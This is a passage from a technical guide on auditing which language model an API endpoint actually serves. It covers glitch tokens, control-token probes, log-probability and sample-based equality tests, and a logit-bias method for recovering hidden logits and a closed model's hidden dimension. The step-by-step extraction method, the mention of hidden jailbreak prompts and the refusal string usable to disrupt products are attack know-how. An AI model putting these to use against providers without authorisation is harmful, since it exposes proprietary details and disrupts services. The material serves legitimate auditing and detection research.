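The phrase had correctly suggested OpenAI's tokenizer, but other explanations were possible when nekofneko found the error. 16x Prompt noted that another company might be using the same tokenizer, which is public. That company's model would make the error only if it had also seen the phrase too rarely to learn it. The test also could not identify which OpenAI model was running, because GPT-4o had the same problem, so OpenRouter could have been serving GPT-4o under a new name.

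The error might also have come from the software between Nekofneko and the model. Nekofneko had reached the model through OpenRouter with a program called Cherry Studio, and 16x Prompt thought a bug between the two was possible. Sending the phrase to OpenRouter directly would have ruled out Cherry Studio. Sending it to a Chinese developer's model through the same two programs would have tested both. Kilo Code's *Quasar Alpha* also raised the possibility that somebody was deliberately imitating OpenAI's API. Copying the format of the replies would be easy, but the imitator would also have needed to know about the phrase and fake the error.

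The same result would be weaker evidence today because OpenAI has since released gpt-oss, which anyone can host and whose tokenizer includes the o200k vocabulary. If gpt-oss also mishandles the phrase, the error can't show that an endpoint is passing requests to OpenAI's paid API.

### Control tokens typed as text

An auditor can also type the written form of a control token, such as the marker that ends a document, into an ordinary message. Servers can handle the marker in several ways, and the table shows what usually happens when the auditor asks the model to repeat the letter A, the marker and the letter B.

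| Server's treatment | Usual reply | Input tokens for the marker | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parses it as a control token | Marker missing, or a confused or shortened reply | One | The tokenizer has this marker |
| Splits it into ordinary tokens | Exact copy | Several | The server treats user text as plain text, or the tokenizer lacks the marker |
| Deletes it | "AB" | None | A filter removes the marker |
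| Escapes it | Copy with added or changed characters | Several | A filter rewrites the marker |

Only parsing is direct evidence about the model's tokenizer. The other three outcomes are mostly evidence about the server, since a gateway in front of any model could produce them.

A parsed control marker can look like a deleted one, because a model often treats an unfamiliar control token as a blank. The auditor can use usage figures to tell them apart, since a parsed marker still counts as one token. Without usage figures, the auditor can compare the marker with an invented one in the same style. If both disappear, the server is probably filtering anything with that punctuation. If only the real one disappears, the cause may be the tokenizer or a filter with a list of known markers. To distinguish these, the auditor can try markers from other developers, since a general security filter might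 remove them all, while a tokenizer will normally parse only its own.

A filter on the reply can also remove a marker that the model copied correctly. To check for this, the auditor can ask the model to write the marker with a hyphen between each pair of characters. A filter that matches only the exact marker will miss this version.

When henry typed DeepSeek's start and end markers, the model mostly treated them as blanks to fill in from context. The reasoning markers caused problems only when R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, was switched on. The end-of-reasoning marker made R1 stop reasoning early, while V3 handled it as normal text. V3 and R1 have the same tokenizer, so this difference came from training or the server's handling of reasoning. A tester could use it to tell the two models apart.

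Sometimes the model itself produces a control token. In Land and Bartolo's tests, Mistral's "large" model occasionally replied with its tool-call marker and a numbered reserve token. Mistral later confirmed that both were in the tokenizer of its open model 8x22B. A control token in the reply is better evidence than one parsed in the input, because a filter in front of the model is unlikely to have added another developer's markers to the reply.

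Software versions can also change the outcome. The first published tokenizers for Gemma and Yi had control tokens for HTML tags but split typed tags into pieces before those tokens could apply. Google fixed the problem in Gemma after Land and Bartolo reported it. Two hosts serving the same Gemma weights could therefore handle the same HTML tag differently.

### Characters that change before they reach the model

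A probe string works only if it reaches the model unchanged. Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's characters, often allows more than one way to write the same visible text. The letter é can be a single character, which takes two bytes, or a plain *e* followed by a separate accent, which takes three. Many programs apply Unicode normalisation, which converts such variants to one form, so the model receives the same input whichever version the caller sent.

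NFKC normalisation goes further and replaces the long s (ſ), an old form of the letter, with an ordinary *s*. Land and Bartolo found many under-trained tokens with a long s in Gemma's vocabulary, including an old spelling of the German word *müssen*. If a wrapper applied NFKC, Gemma would receive the modern spelling and copy it without difficulty, and the auditor might wrongly rule Gemma out.

If the endpoint reports token counts, the auditor can send both versions of a character and compare the counts. If a candidate's tokenizer produces different counts for the two versions but the endpoint always reports the same count, something has probably normalised the text before tokenization. The auditor should run the candidate's full tokenizer for this comparison, because some tokenizers normalise text themselves.

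Line endings cause a similar problem. Many of Mistral's under-trained tokens are groups of punctuation marks followed by a carriage return, a character that Windows files use at the end of each line. A web form or gateway that converts carriage returns to ordinary line breaks would remove the character that makes these strings useful.

Rare characters can also distinguish between tokenizers that work on bytes. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, and byte-pair encoding may create tokens that contain only part of a character. About half of DeepSeek's vocabulary looked broken to henry for this reason. An auditor can't send part of a character, but can send a whole one that has its own token in one vocabulary and not in another. For instance, Mistral's tokenizer has a token for U+EFC0, a character with no official meaning, and the model has hardly learned that token. A tokenizer without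 that entry would normally encode the character as three byte tokens.

StarCoder2's vocabulary lacks the byte F1, and its tokenizer substitutes the end-of-document marker wherever that byte occurs. The byte appears only in characters that Unicode has not yet assigned. If a server passed such a character through, StarCoder2 would receive a false end-of-document marker, while most other models would receive an unfamiliar character. Few services are likely to run StarCoder2 today, but tokenizer faults of this kind are very distinctive.

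### Documented test strings

A developer may also publish a string that triggers a fixed response, so that customers can test their software. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* included a long test string that was supposed to make the company's API stop its reply and give "refusal" as the reason. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, pointed out that the string could reveal when a product was using Claude.

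A refusal of this exact string was good evidence that the message had reached Anthropic's systems, especially if the service answered normally when one character was changed. But the refusal didn't show which Claude model was running, and any operator could have copied the behaviour, since the string was public.

The lack of a refusal was never good evidence that a model was not Claude. Frichette advised developers to filter the string out, because attackers could use it to interrupt a product. In *Blocking Claude*, aphyr reports that Claude ignored the string in ordinary paragraphs of a web page and reacted only when it was marked up as code. Claude also often read a stored copy of a page, so a newly added string could have no effect.

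The test no longer works. Frichette reports that Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026, and by November it was gone from Anthropic's documentation. A second documented string, for hidden reasoning, had already been unreliable in Frichette's tests. The refusal string is now useful only for interpreting old logs. Anyone using a similar string should first check that it still works on the developer's own API.

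### How long the signs last

Ordinary fine-tuning probably leaves many under-trained tokens unchanged, because the new training text rarely contains them either. DeepSeek trained R1 from V3, and henry found that all of V3's anomalous tokens carried over to R1. He excluded the smaller "distilled" versions of R1 because DeepSeek built them on other companies' models, and they are much closer to those models than to R1. The Japanese company Rakuten extended Mistral's vocabulary and continued training the model on new text, but U+EFC0 was still under-trained in the resulting model.

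An experiment with artificial fingerprints also suggests that a model's responses to these tokens are stable. In *UTF*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained small open models to answer one sequence of under-trained tokens with another. Llama 2 7B Chat still gave the trained answer after further fine-tuning on each of four datasets, the largest with about 200,000 examples. But they had repeated the pair over 30 rounds of training. A mistake that a model makes without such training might disappear more easily, and they didn't test any mistakes of that kind.

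Strings that a model mishandles usually stop working as a test when the tokenizer changes. Land and Bartolo found strings that Claude 2.1 mishandled, but none of them worked on Claude 3, which has a different tokenizer. Strings that GPT-4 mishandled were also unsuitable for GPT-4o. GPT-5 uses the same tokenizer family as GPT-4o, so strings that work on one are reasonable candidates for the other, but the auditor still has to check each one.

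Developers and hosts can also remove the signs deliberately. Rumbelow and Watkins noted that ChatGPT appeared to have been patched by 14 February 2023, less than two weeks after the Twitter thread, although other OpenAI models still behaved strangely. Sun and colleagues later showed that a host can remove leftover fragments from a tokenizer without retraining the model. The tokenizer then splits those fragments into more common tokens, which would defeat a repeat-back test based on them. Their method does not remove non-Latin tokens, so a Chinese or Korean probe string should still work.

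There seems to be no published survey of how many natural anomalies survive fine-tuning or how often unrelated models make the same mistake, so an auditor can't assign the test a general error rate. The test is most reliable when the auditor has access to reference copies of all the likely candidates on the same day and can measure how often each one fails, instead of relying on an old list of glitch tokens.

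## Comparing log-probabilities with a reference model

Under-trained tokens can suggest a model's family, but an auditor can use log-probabilities to test whether an endpoint runs a particular set of weights. An API that returns them usually lists the most probable tokens at each position in the reply, with the log-probability of each. The listed tokens come from the model's vocabulary, so they help identify the tokenizer. The log-probabilities depend on the weights, so the auditor can compare them with those of a known reference model.

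### Which services return log-probabilities

For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a one-letter message to all 813 endpoints then listed on OpenRouter. Of the 710 that replied, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities on request. These endpoints included every available xAI model, several OpenAI models such as the GPT-4.1 series, and open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families.

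Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, obtained longer lists from Azure than Chauvin and colleagues did, perhaps because they did not go through OpenRouter or because Azure had changed its limit.

| Service in 2025 | Tokens listed per position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI and Azure, through OpenRouter | 5 | Chauvin and colleagues |
| xAI, through OpenRouter | 8 | Chauvin and colleagues |
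| Other providers with log-probabilities, through OpenRouter | 20 | Chauvin and colleagues |
| GPT-4o on Azure | 20 | Kainan and Zychlinski |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20 | Kainan and Zychlinski |

*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, October 2026) still gave 20 as the number of log-probabilities that many leading APIs expose, though it named no services. The 2025 figures may no longer hold for a given endpoint, because providers change their limits without notice. On 24 September 2025, for example, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. The surest check is to send the endpoint one short request with log-probabilities turned on and see whether the reply contains them.

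Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can get its log-probabilities, regardless of what commercial hosts allow. Chauvin and colleagues used vLLM, a free server program, and Kainan and Zychlinski recorded values for the whole vocabulary of several small models. A local reference model can therefore give a value for every token the endpoint lists, as long as the two share a vocabulary.

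### Reading the vocabulary from the list

A listed token that is missing from a candidate's vocabulary rules that candidate out. If *sl* appeared in a list, the first toy tokenizer could not have produced it, because it learned only *lo* and *low*. A token's absence from the list doesn't show that it is missing from the model's vocabulary, since the model may have assigned it a low probability.

The auditor should ask for a reply in Chinese or a programming language, because English words are as uninformative here as they are in token counting. A single request that returns 20 tokens at each of 16 positions gives 320 entries, although many will be repeats. The entries include candidate tokens that the model didn't output, which an auditor could not find from the token boundaries in the reply.

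Some APIs also return each token's number. The same string can have different numbers in two vocabularies, so the number can distinguish between vocabularies that share the string. A number can also rule out any vocabulary too small to contain it. For example, a token numbered 150,000 can't come from OpenAI's cl100k_base. A run of matching strings and numbers is strong evidence for a vocabulary, but a developer who extends someone else's vocabulary may keep the old numbers.

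A test of the tokenizer has to use token numbers from the server. Kainan and Zychlinski got these directly from Gemini, but for GPT-4o they looked up the returned strings in tiktoken. That was adequate for their purpose, predicting refusals and other stock replies from the first token. It would be circular as a test of the tokenizer, because anyone using tiktoken has already assumed that the tokenizer is OpenAI's.

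The displayed strings can also change when the model doesn't. Chauvin and colleagues saw this on an endpoint run by the provider Chutes, where the displayed strings changed but their probabilities stayed the same. They attributed it to a superficial change in the tokenizer. A mismatch in spaces or unusual characters is therefore weaker evidence of a different model than a mismatch in ordinary letters.

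### Comparing the values

Once the vocabulary fits, the auditor can compare the values themselves:

1. Choose a few short prompts and send each one to the endpoint and to the reference model. Use the same chat template, temperature and reasoning setting for both.
2. Ask for one output token, or the smallest number allowed, and the longest available list.
3. Repeat each request at least ten times on both sides.
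4. Average the log-probability of each token on each side.
5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens.

If $\bar a_i$ is the endpoint's average for token $i$, $\bar r_i$ is the reference model's, and $n$ is the number of different tokens listed by either side, the result is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert \bar a_i - \bar r_i \rvert.$$

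A token near the bottom of the list may appear in some replies and not in others. When a token is missing, Chauvin and colleagues assign it the lowest log-probability in that reply's list, because it can't have been more probable than that.

The table gives invented averages for three tokens. The last column is the mean absolute difference from the first reference batch.

| Source | blue | red | green | $S$ |
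|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, first batch | −0.41 | −1.41 | −2.41 | – |
| Reference, second batch | −0.42 | −1.40 | −2.38 | 0.017 |
| Endpoint A | −0.40 | −1.43 | −2.44 | 0.020 |
| Endpoint B | −0.60 | −1.20 | −2.00 | 0.270 |

Endpoint B differs from the reference by 0.19, 0.21 and 0.41, an average of 0.27. The two reference batches came from the same model, so their difference of 0.017 is noise. One comparison is not enough to set a threshold, so the auditor should compare many pairs of reference batches. If 95% of those comparisons gave a difference below 0.03, Endpoint A would be within the normal range and Endpoint B would be far outside it.

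Chauvin and colleagues instead use a permutation test, which needs no separate threshold. They pool the replies from both sides, split them at random into two new groups, and recalculate $S$. After many random splits, the p-value is the share that gave an $S$ at least as large as the original. Three replies from each side are too few for this test. The six replies can be split in only 20 ways, and swapping the two groups gives the same $S$, so the exact p-value can't fall below 2/20, or 0.1. With four replies from each side, the minimum is 2/70, or about 0.03.

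A low p-value means the two services behave differently, but they may still run the same weights. Different hardware can cause small, consistent differences between two honest hosts, and the test will detect them given enough replies. An auditor who wants to identify the model should also measure $S$ for other trusted hosts of the same weights and for rival candidates. The claim is credible if the endpoint is about as far from the reference as the trusted hosts are, and much closer to the reference than to any rival.

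Hidden system prompts also change the log-probabilities. Kainan and Zychlinski asked three small models for a Black Forest cake recipe, with and without a system prompt that forbade giving it. The prohibition moved the first token's log-probabilities towards those typical of refusals. Sending the same system prompt to both the tested model and the reference model may help, because on some servers it replaces the hidden one.

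### Why identical requests give different values

A server usually processes several callers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is and can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A large model does billions of such calculations for each token, and the small differences can change the logits.

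These differences can change the text of a reply. Parikh cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 runs of Qwen3 235B at temperature zero produced 80 different completions. At that temperature, a tiny difference changes which token is chosen only when the top two are nearly tied. But every later token depends on the ones before it, so a single changed token can make the rest of the reply completely different. This is one reason to compare the first token's values instead of whole replies.

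Successive requests may also reach different machines. Chauvin and colleagues plotted the values that GPT-4.1 returned for the message "x" over two weeks in August 2025, and each token's value fluctuated around its own average. Averaging repeated calls reduces this noise but can't remove a consistent difference, such as the slight one that may arise when a host stores the weights at lower precision.

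### Tracking an endpoint over time

Chauvin and colleagues designed their test to show whether an endpoint had changed, so their reference was the same endpoint at an earlier time. They sent only the letter "x" and asked for one token. Longer prompts worked better by only about one percentage point.

To measure sensitivity, they made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. They fine-tuned some, added random noise to others, and removed weights from the rest. They scored each method by the chance that a changed model would look more different from the original than an unchanged one would, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The methods they compared included a test based on algebra questions and Model Equality Testing, which compares samples of text.

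| Method | Score | Cost of sampling hourly for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The log-probability test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, or the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights. It was much less reliable on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. After one step on a small Qwen model, ordinary fine-tuning had changed the weights about 3,000 times as much as LoRA had.

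They also tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. They counted a change only if $S$ was far above the endpoint's usual noise and also above 1, which roughly means that a typical listed token had become 2.7 times more or less probable. The method could not show what had changed. When they asked providers about some earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

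An auditor can use such a record to check whether earlier identification evidence still applies to the endpoint. A provider could defeat the simplest version of this check by recognising the message "x" and returning stored values, so the auditor should vary the prompts.

### Detecting small changes without log-probabilities

Most endpoints in the OpenRouter survey did not return log-probabilities. A later method gets some of the same sensitivity from the text alone, using prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, call these border inputs. If one token's logit is higher than the other's by $\delta$, and no other token is likely, its probability at temperature $T$ is

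$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta/T}}.$$

When the two tokens have equal logits, each has a probability of 50%. If a change to the model raises one logit by 0.05, that token's probability rises to only 51% at a temperature of 1, but to 99% at a temperature of 0.01. At the lower temperature, a few short replies can therefore reveal the change.

To find border inputs, they sent many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those that produced more than one answer. They found at least one for 78% of the 131 endpoints. Using five such prompts with three replies each, the method scored 0.9 on a set of altered models, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. They also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these, a switch from Mistral 7B to Ministral 3 14B.

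Border inputs may also provide some evidence of a model's identity. A prompt that was a border input on one host was more likely to be one on another host of the same model (odds ratio 2.40), but barely more likely to be one on a different model (odds ratio 1.07). A single shared border input is weak evidence, so an auditor would need many of them, along with a reference host to estimate how much overlap to expect.

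### Model Equality Testing

An auditor can also compare a sample of replies from the endpoint with a sample from the reference. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) asked models to continue 25 short Wikipedia extracts in five languages, with an average of ten replies per prompt. They measured the similarity of two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions where the tokens or characters matched.

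The test compares the similarity within each sample with the similarity between the samples. Suppose two reference replies match at 20 positions on average, two endpoint replies at 22, and a reference reply and an endpoint reply at 15. The score is 20 + 22 − (2 × 15) = 12. If all three averages were 20, the score would be zero. The auditor can then randomly reshuffle the replies, as before, to find out how large a score would arise by chance.

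In experiments that changed the weights' precision or added a watermark, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. It almost always detected a completely different model. The exceptions were pairs of Llama models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, which it told apart about three-quarters of the time.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 per audit. They accepted an endpoint if it matched Meta's weights at either full or 16-bit precision, and 11 endpoints matched neither. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, while all those of Azure, Deepinfra, Anyscale and Together AI passed. Liang co-founded Together AI, but the paper states that its authors did not share the results with any tested provider before publication.

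The 11 failures do not show that providers had substituted other models. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its sample replies were unusually similar to one another, so the cause could be different sampling settings rather than a different model.

### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that needs only one reply from the endpoint for each prompt. It works as follows:

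1. Send 100 ordinary user prompts to the endpoint, once each, and collect 100 replies to every prompt from a local copy of the claimed model.
2. Use the local copy to rank each token in each reply by how probable it was at that point. The most probable token has rank 1.
3. Average the logarithms of the ranks in each reply. A reply whose three tokens have ranks 1, 1 and 3 scores (0 + 0 + 1.10)/3, or 0.37.
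4. Find where the endpoint's reply falls among the 100 local scores for the same prompt. If it is higher than 80 of them, its position is 0.80.
5. Check whether the positions for all the prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If both models are the same, the endpoint's reply is equally likely to rank anywhere among the local replies. Too many positions near 1 would mean that the endpoint often picks tokens to which the claimed model assigns low probability. The endpoint doesn't need to return log-probabilities, because the local copy calculates all the scores. The prompts also look like normal traffic, so a dishonest provider would find it harder to recognise the audit and send those requests to the genuine model.

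The rank-based test was usually better than Model Equality Testing at detecting models stored at 4-bit precision, but neither could reliably detect the 8-bit versions of Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The rank-based test was also less affected by formatting. One Mistral endpoint left out the space at the start of each reply, and Model Equality Testing flagged it every time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rate fell to 21%, close to the rank-based test's 19%.

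### Honest endpoints that fail

Both tests can reject the right weights if the host has added a system prompt. Wang and colleagues tested this on five small open models, keeping the weights the same and adding a single space, a one-line instruction to be helpful, or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. Across the 15 combinations, Model Equality Testing rejected the unchanged model ten times (67%), and the rank-based test did so eight times (53%). With only a single space added, Model Equality Testing rejected three of the five models.

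These percentages are rough because they come from only five models, all small, and larger models may respond differently. The rejections are errors only if the auditor wants to know about the weights. Zhu and colleagues count detecting hidden prompts as a success, because their test checks whether the endpoint behaves exactly like the claimed model. The test was good at detecting hidden jailbreak prompts, which try to make a model ignore its safety training.

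A pass is easier to interpret because, without added prompts, both tests rejected all 630 pairs of different models that Wang and colleagues formed from 36 open models. An endpoint that passes is therefore unlikely to be running an entirely different model on the tested requests, though it may be running an 8-bit version of the claimed one. After a failure, the auditor should check the input token count for signs of a hidden prefix and try other hosts of the same weights before alleging a substitution.

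### Finding a reference

All these methods need a named candidate and a trustworthy copy of it. For an open-weight model, the auditor can run the published weights, but the largest models need expensive hardware, and a copy rented from another host may have its own hidden prompt or lower precision. For a closed model, the developer's own API can serve as the reference for testing a reseller. The log-probability comparison works here only if both services return log-probabilities. The rank-based test does not work here because it needs a model that can score any reply. Model Equality Testing needs only text from both sides.

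If the true model isn't among the candidates, the tests can only reject them one by one. Ox Alpha, for example, proved to be GLM-5.3-Flash. Tests against GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and the unrelated Step 3.7 Flash would probably have rejected all three without showing that the two GLM models came from the right family.

The size of the differences might hint at the model's family, since Gao and colleagues measured the distances between 13 models and found that models from the same family were usually close together. But some generations of OpenAI's GPT models were far apart, so an unknown model could be far from every available model in its own family. Even then, an auditor can use the log-probabilities to examine the vocabulary and, with enough requests, to recover unlisted logits and measure the hidden dimension.

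## Measuring the hidden dimension from logits

An API that lists 20 log-probabilities at each position leaves out about 100,000 others. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently describe how to recover the missing values from OpenAI's API. An auditor can use these values to calculate the model's hidden dimension, which developers of closed models usually keep secret. The calculation doesn't require a reference model, so it is an option when none of the known candidates fits. But the method relied on an API setting that most large providers have since removed or restricted.

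### Why the logits reveal the dimension

The network computes the logits for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens by multiplying its internal vector $h$, of length $d$, by a matrix $W$, which has a row for each token and $d$ columns:

$$z = Wh = h_1 c_1 + h_2 c_2 + \cdots + h_d c_d,$$

where $c_1, \ldots, c_d$ are the columns of $W$. The prompt changes the numbers $h_1, \ldots, h_d$ but not the columns. Every list of logits is therefore a weighted sum of the same $d$ columns and lies in a space of at most $d$ dimensions. For Llama 3 70B, $V$ is 128,256 and $d$ is 8,192. Researchers call this restriction the softmax bottleneck.

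To measure $d$, the auditor collects the logits for $n$ different prompts, with $n$ larger than $d$, and makes each prompt's logits a column of a matrix $Q$. If $H$ is the matrix of the corresponding internal vectors, then $Q = WH$. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The rank of $Q$ can't exceed $d$, and it equals $d$ if $W$ and $H$ both have rank $d$. So the auditor adds prompts until the rank stops rising.

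APIs return log-probabilities instead of logits, which can raise the count by one. The softmax subtracts the same constant from every logit in a reply, but the constant differs between prompts. A list of log-probabilities is therefore a weighted sum of the $d$ columns and one extra column of ones. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) notes that the rank can be as high as $d+1$ as a result. The auditor can cancel the constant by subtracting one token's log-probability from all the others, or by subtracting the list's average from every entry.

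### An example with five tokens

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and $d = 2$, and three prompts produce the internal vectors (1, 1), (2, 0) and (3, 1).

| Token | Row of $W$ | Logit 1 | Logit 2 | Logit 3 | Log-prob. 1 | Log-prob. 2 | Log-prob. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 3 | −2.52 | −2.35 | −4.07 |
| red | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2.52 | −4.35 | −6.07 |
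| green | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 4 | −1.52 | −2.35 | −3.07 |
| black | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | −3.52 | −2.35 | −5.07 |
| white | (2, 1) | 3 | 4 | 7 | −0.52 | −0.35 | −0.07 |

The third column of logits is the sum of the first two. Any further prompt would also produce a weighted sum of those two columns, so the rank would stay at two.

For every token, the third log-probability is 0.80 higher than the sum of the first two, and no weighting of the first two columns can remove that difference. The rank is therefore three, and it would stay at three if the auditor added a fourth prompt.

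Subtracting blue's log-probability from the others corrects this. For red, green, black and white, the first prompt then gives (0, 1, −1, 2), the second (−2, 0, 0, 2) and the third (−2, 1, −1, 4). The third list is again the sum of the first two, and the rank is two.

### Separating the model from the noise

Rounding errors in a real model's logits make every column slightly independent, so an exact calculation of the rank would just give the number of prompts. Both teams instead used singular value decomposition, which measures how far the data extend in each independent direction. The first $d$ singular values are large because they come from the model, and the rest are tiny because they come from rounding. Carlini and colleagues located this drop by looking for the largest ratio between consecutive values.

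On five of the six open models they tried, this gave the published hidden dimension or one less. For example, it gave exactly 8,192 for LLaMA 65B, and 2,047 instead of 2,048 for Pythia 1.4B. The exception was GPT-2 Small, for which it gave 757 instead of 768. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small effectively uses only 757 dimensions, so a measurement slightly below the published figure doesn't mean the model is a different one.

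Errors in the data increase the measured hidden dimension. A corrupted list of logits probably lies outside the model's space and adds a dimension. If a gateway switches models partway through, the error would be larger, since two unrelated models with hidden dimensions of 4,096 could together look like one model with a hidden dimension of 8,192.

### Recovering the logits an API doesn't list

Some APIs let the caller add a number, called a logit bias, to the logit of a chosen token before the softmax. Developers use it to block or encourage certain words. OpenAI's API accepted biases from −100 to 100 on as many as 300 tokens. An auditor can use this setting to bring an unlisted token into the list:

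1. Send a prompt and note the most probable token, $R$.
2. Send the prompt again with a large bias $B$ on an unlisted token $i$, so that it enters the list.
3. Record the log-probabilities of both tokens, $y_i$ and $y_R$, from the second reply.
4. Subtract one from the other and take away the bias, which gives the difference between the original logits:

$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B.$$

The bias changes the softmax constant, but both log-probabilities in the reply contain the same constant, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Suppose the toy model's API lists only two tokens, which for the first prompt are white and green. With a bias of 10 on black, the list shows black at −0.0015 and white at −7.0015. Black's log-probability is 7 higher than white's, and subtracting the bias of 10 leaves −3, so black's logit is 3 below white's, as the table shows.

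If the API lists $K$ tokens, each request can reveal $K-1$ new logits, because the reference token takes one place. With $K=5$, recovering every logit for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 25,000 requests per prompt. Measuring the hidden dimension $d$ takes far fewer requests per prompt, because the auditor needs the logits of only slightly more than $d$ tokens. The auditor must repeat this for slightly more than $d$ prompts, so the total is about $d^2/(K-1)$ requests, or 4.2 million for a hidden dimension of 4,096.

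The method still works, but more slowly, if the API returns no log-probabilities. The auditor raises the bias on a token until the model chooses it, and the bias at that point equals the gap between that token's logit and the top one. Carlini and colleagues' best version took 3.7 requests per logit, compared with 0.25 when the API returned five log-probabilities.

Once the auditor has complete logits for $d$ independent prompts, any new output is a weighted sum of them, so about $d$ of its values are usually enough to calculate the rest. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used this in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* to compress the outputs of several Llama models. They estimated that a GPT-3.5 Turbo output would need only about 4,600 log-probabilities instead of 100,277. The compression let them reconstruct hidden prompts using many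 positions in a reply instead of one. On Llama 2 Chat, their best version recovered 51% of test prompts exactly, compared with 23% for the best earlier method based on log-probabilities. The method could help an auditor read a hidden prefix, but they first had to train a separate program on outputs from the target model.

### OpenAI's models in 2024

Carlini and colleagues measured five OpenAI models with the company's permission:

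| Model | Hidden dimension | Requests | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | Under 2 million | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | Under 4 million | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | Under 4 million | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | Under 40 million | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | Under 40 million | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five measurements were exactly right but asked the team not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. This is unusually good evidence for a test of closed models, because outsiders can rarely check the answer. The team also recovered ada's final matrix $W$ for $4 and babbage's for $12, apart from an unknown $d \times d$ transformation that can't be determined from the outputs.

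To estimate the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 outputs from version 0125 in February 2024. The singular values of those outputs dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They report that their methods can extract such information for under $1,000. OpenAI's API seemed to switch between copies of the model that gave slightly different values, so they left two tokens unbiased in every request and used the difference between those tokens' values to tell the copies apart.

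Their best-known figure, 4,096, is a guess based on this measurement. Developers often choose powers of two, and 4,096 is the nearest one below the drop. Finlayson and colleagues suggested that faulty outputs had raised the reading, since 504 of them would make a hidden dimension of 4,096 look like 4,600. But hidden dimensions aren't always powers of two. The one in babbage-002 is 1,536, and some LLaMA models use 5,120 or 6,656. The measured range also contains 4,608, a multiple of 512 that would fit the measurement without any such errors. In later work, the same researchers used 4,650 as an upper limit.

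They also inferred that GPT-3.5 Turbo had around 7 billion active parameters (the weights it uses for each token), because most known models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 are about that size. This estimate depends on the guess that the hidden dimension is 4,096. They acknowledged that the total number of parameters could be much higher if the model used a mixture of experts, which activates only some of the weights at a time.

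### How providers responded

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Providers have several possible countermeasures:

- They can remove the logit bias setting, though customers then lose a way to control the output.
- They can refuse requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this would make the attack about ten times more expensive.
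- They can add noise to the logits, which may make the model less useful.
- They can limit the number of biased requests for each prompt, but they would have to track requests across users to stop people from sharing the work.
- They can disguise the hidden dimension by adding extra columns to $W$ and random numbers to the internal vector. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look as if it had 1,024 dimensions.

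In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues obtained log-probabilities from xAI and many hosts of open models. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) therefore went too far when it stated that October that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still giving access to log-probabilities, and only for a few models through workarounds. The 2024 method, however, needs a bias as well as log-probabilities.

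By July 2026, most commercial providers no longer let users bias logits and returned a log-probability only for the chosen token, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026). There seems to be no published measurement of a current flagship model by the 2024 method. An auditor can check an endpoint with two requests, the second with a large bias on a token missing from the first response's list of log-probabilities. If the token enters the list and its log-probability reflects the bias, the fast method should work. If the bias changes only the text, the slower search may still be possible.

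### Measuring without a bias

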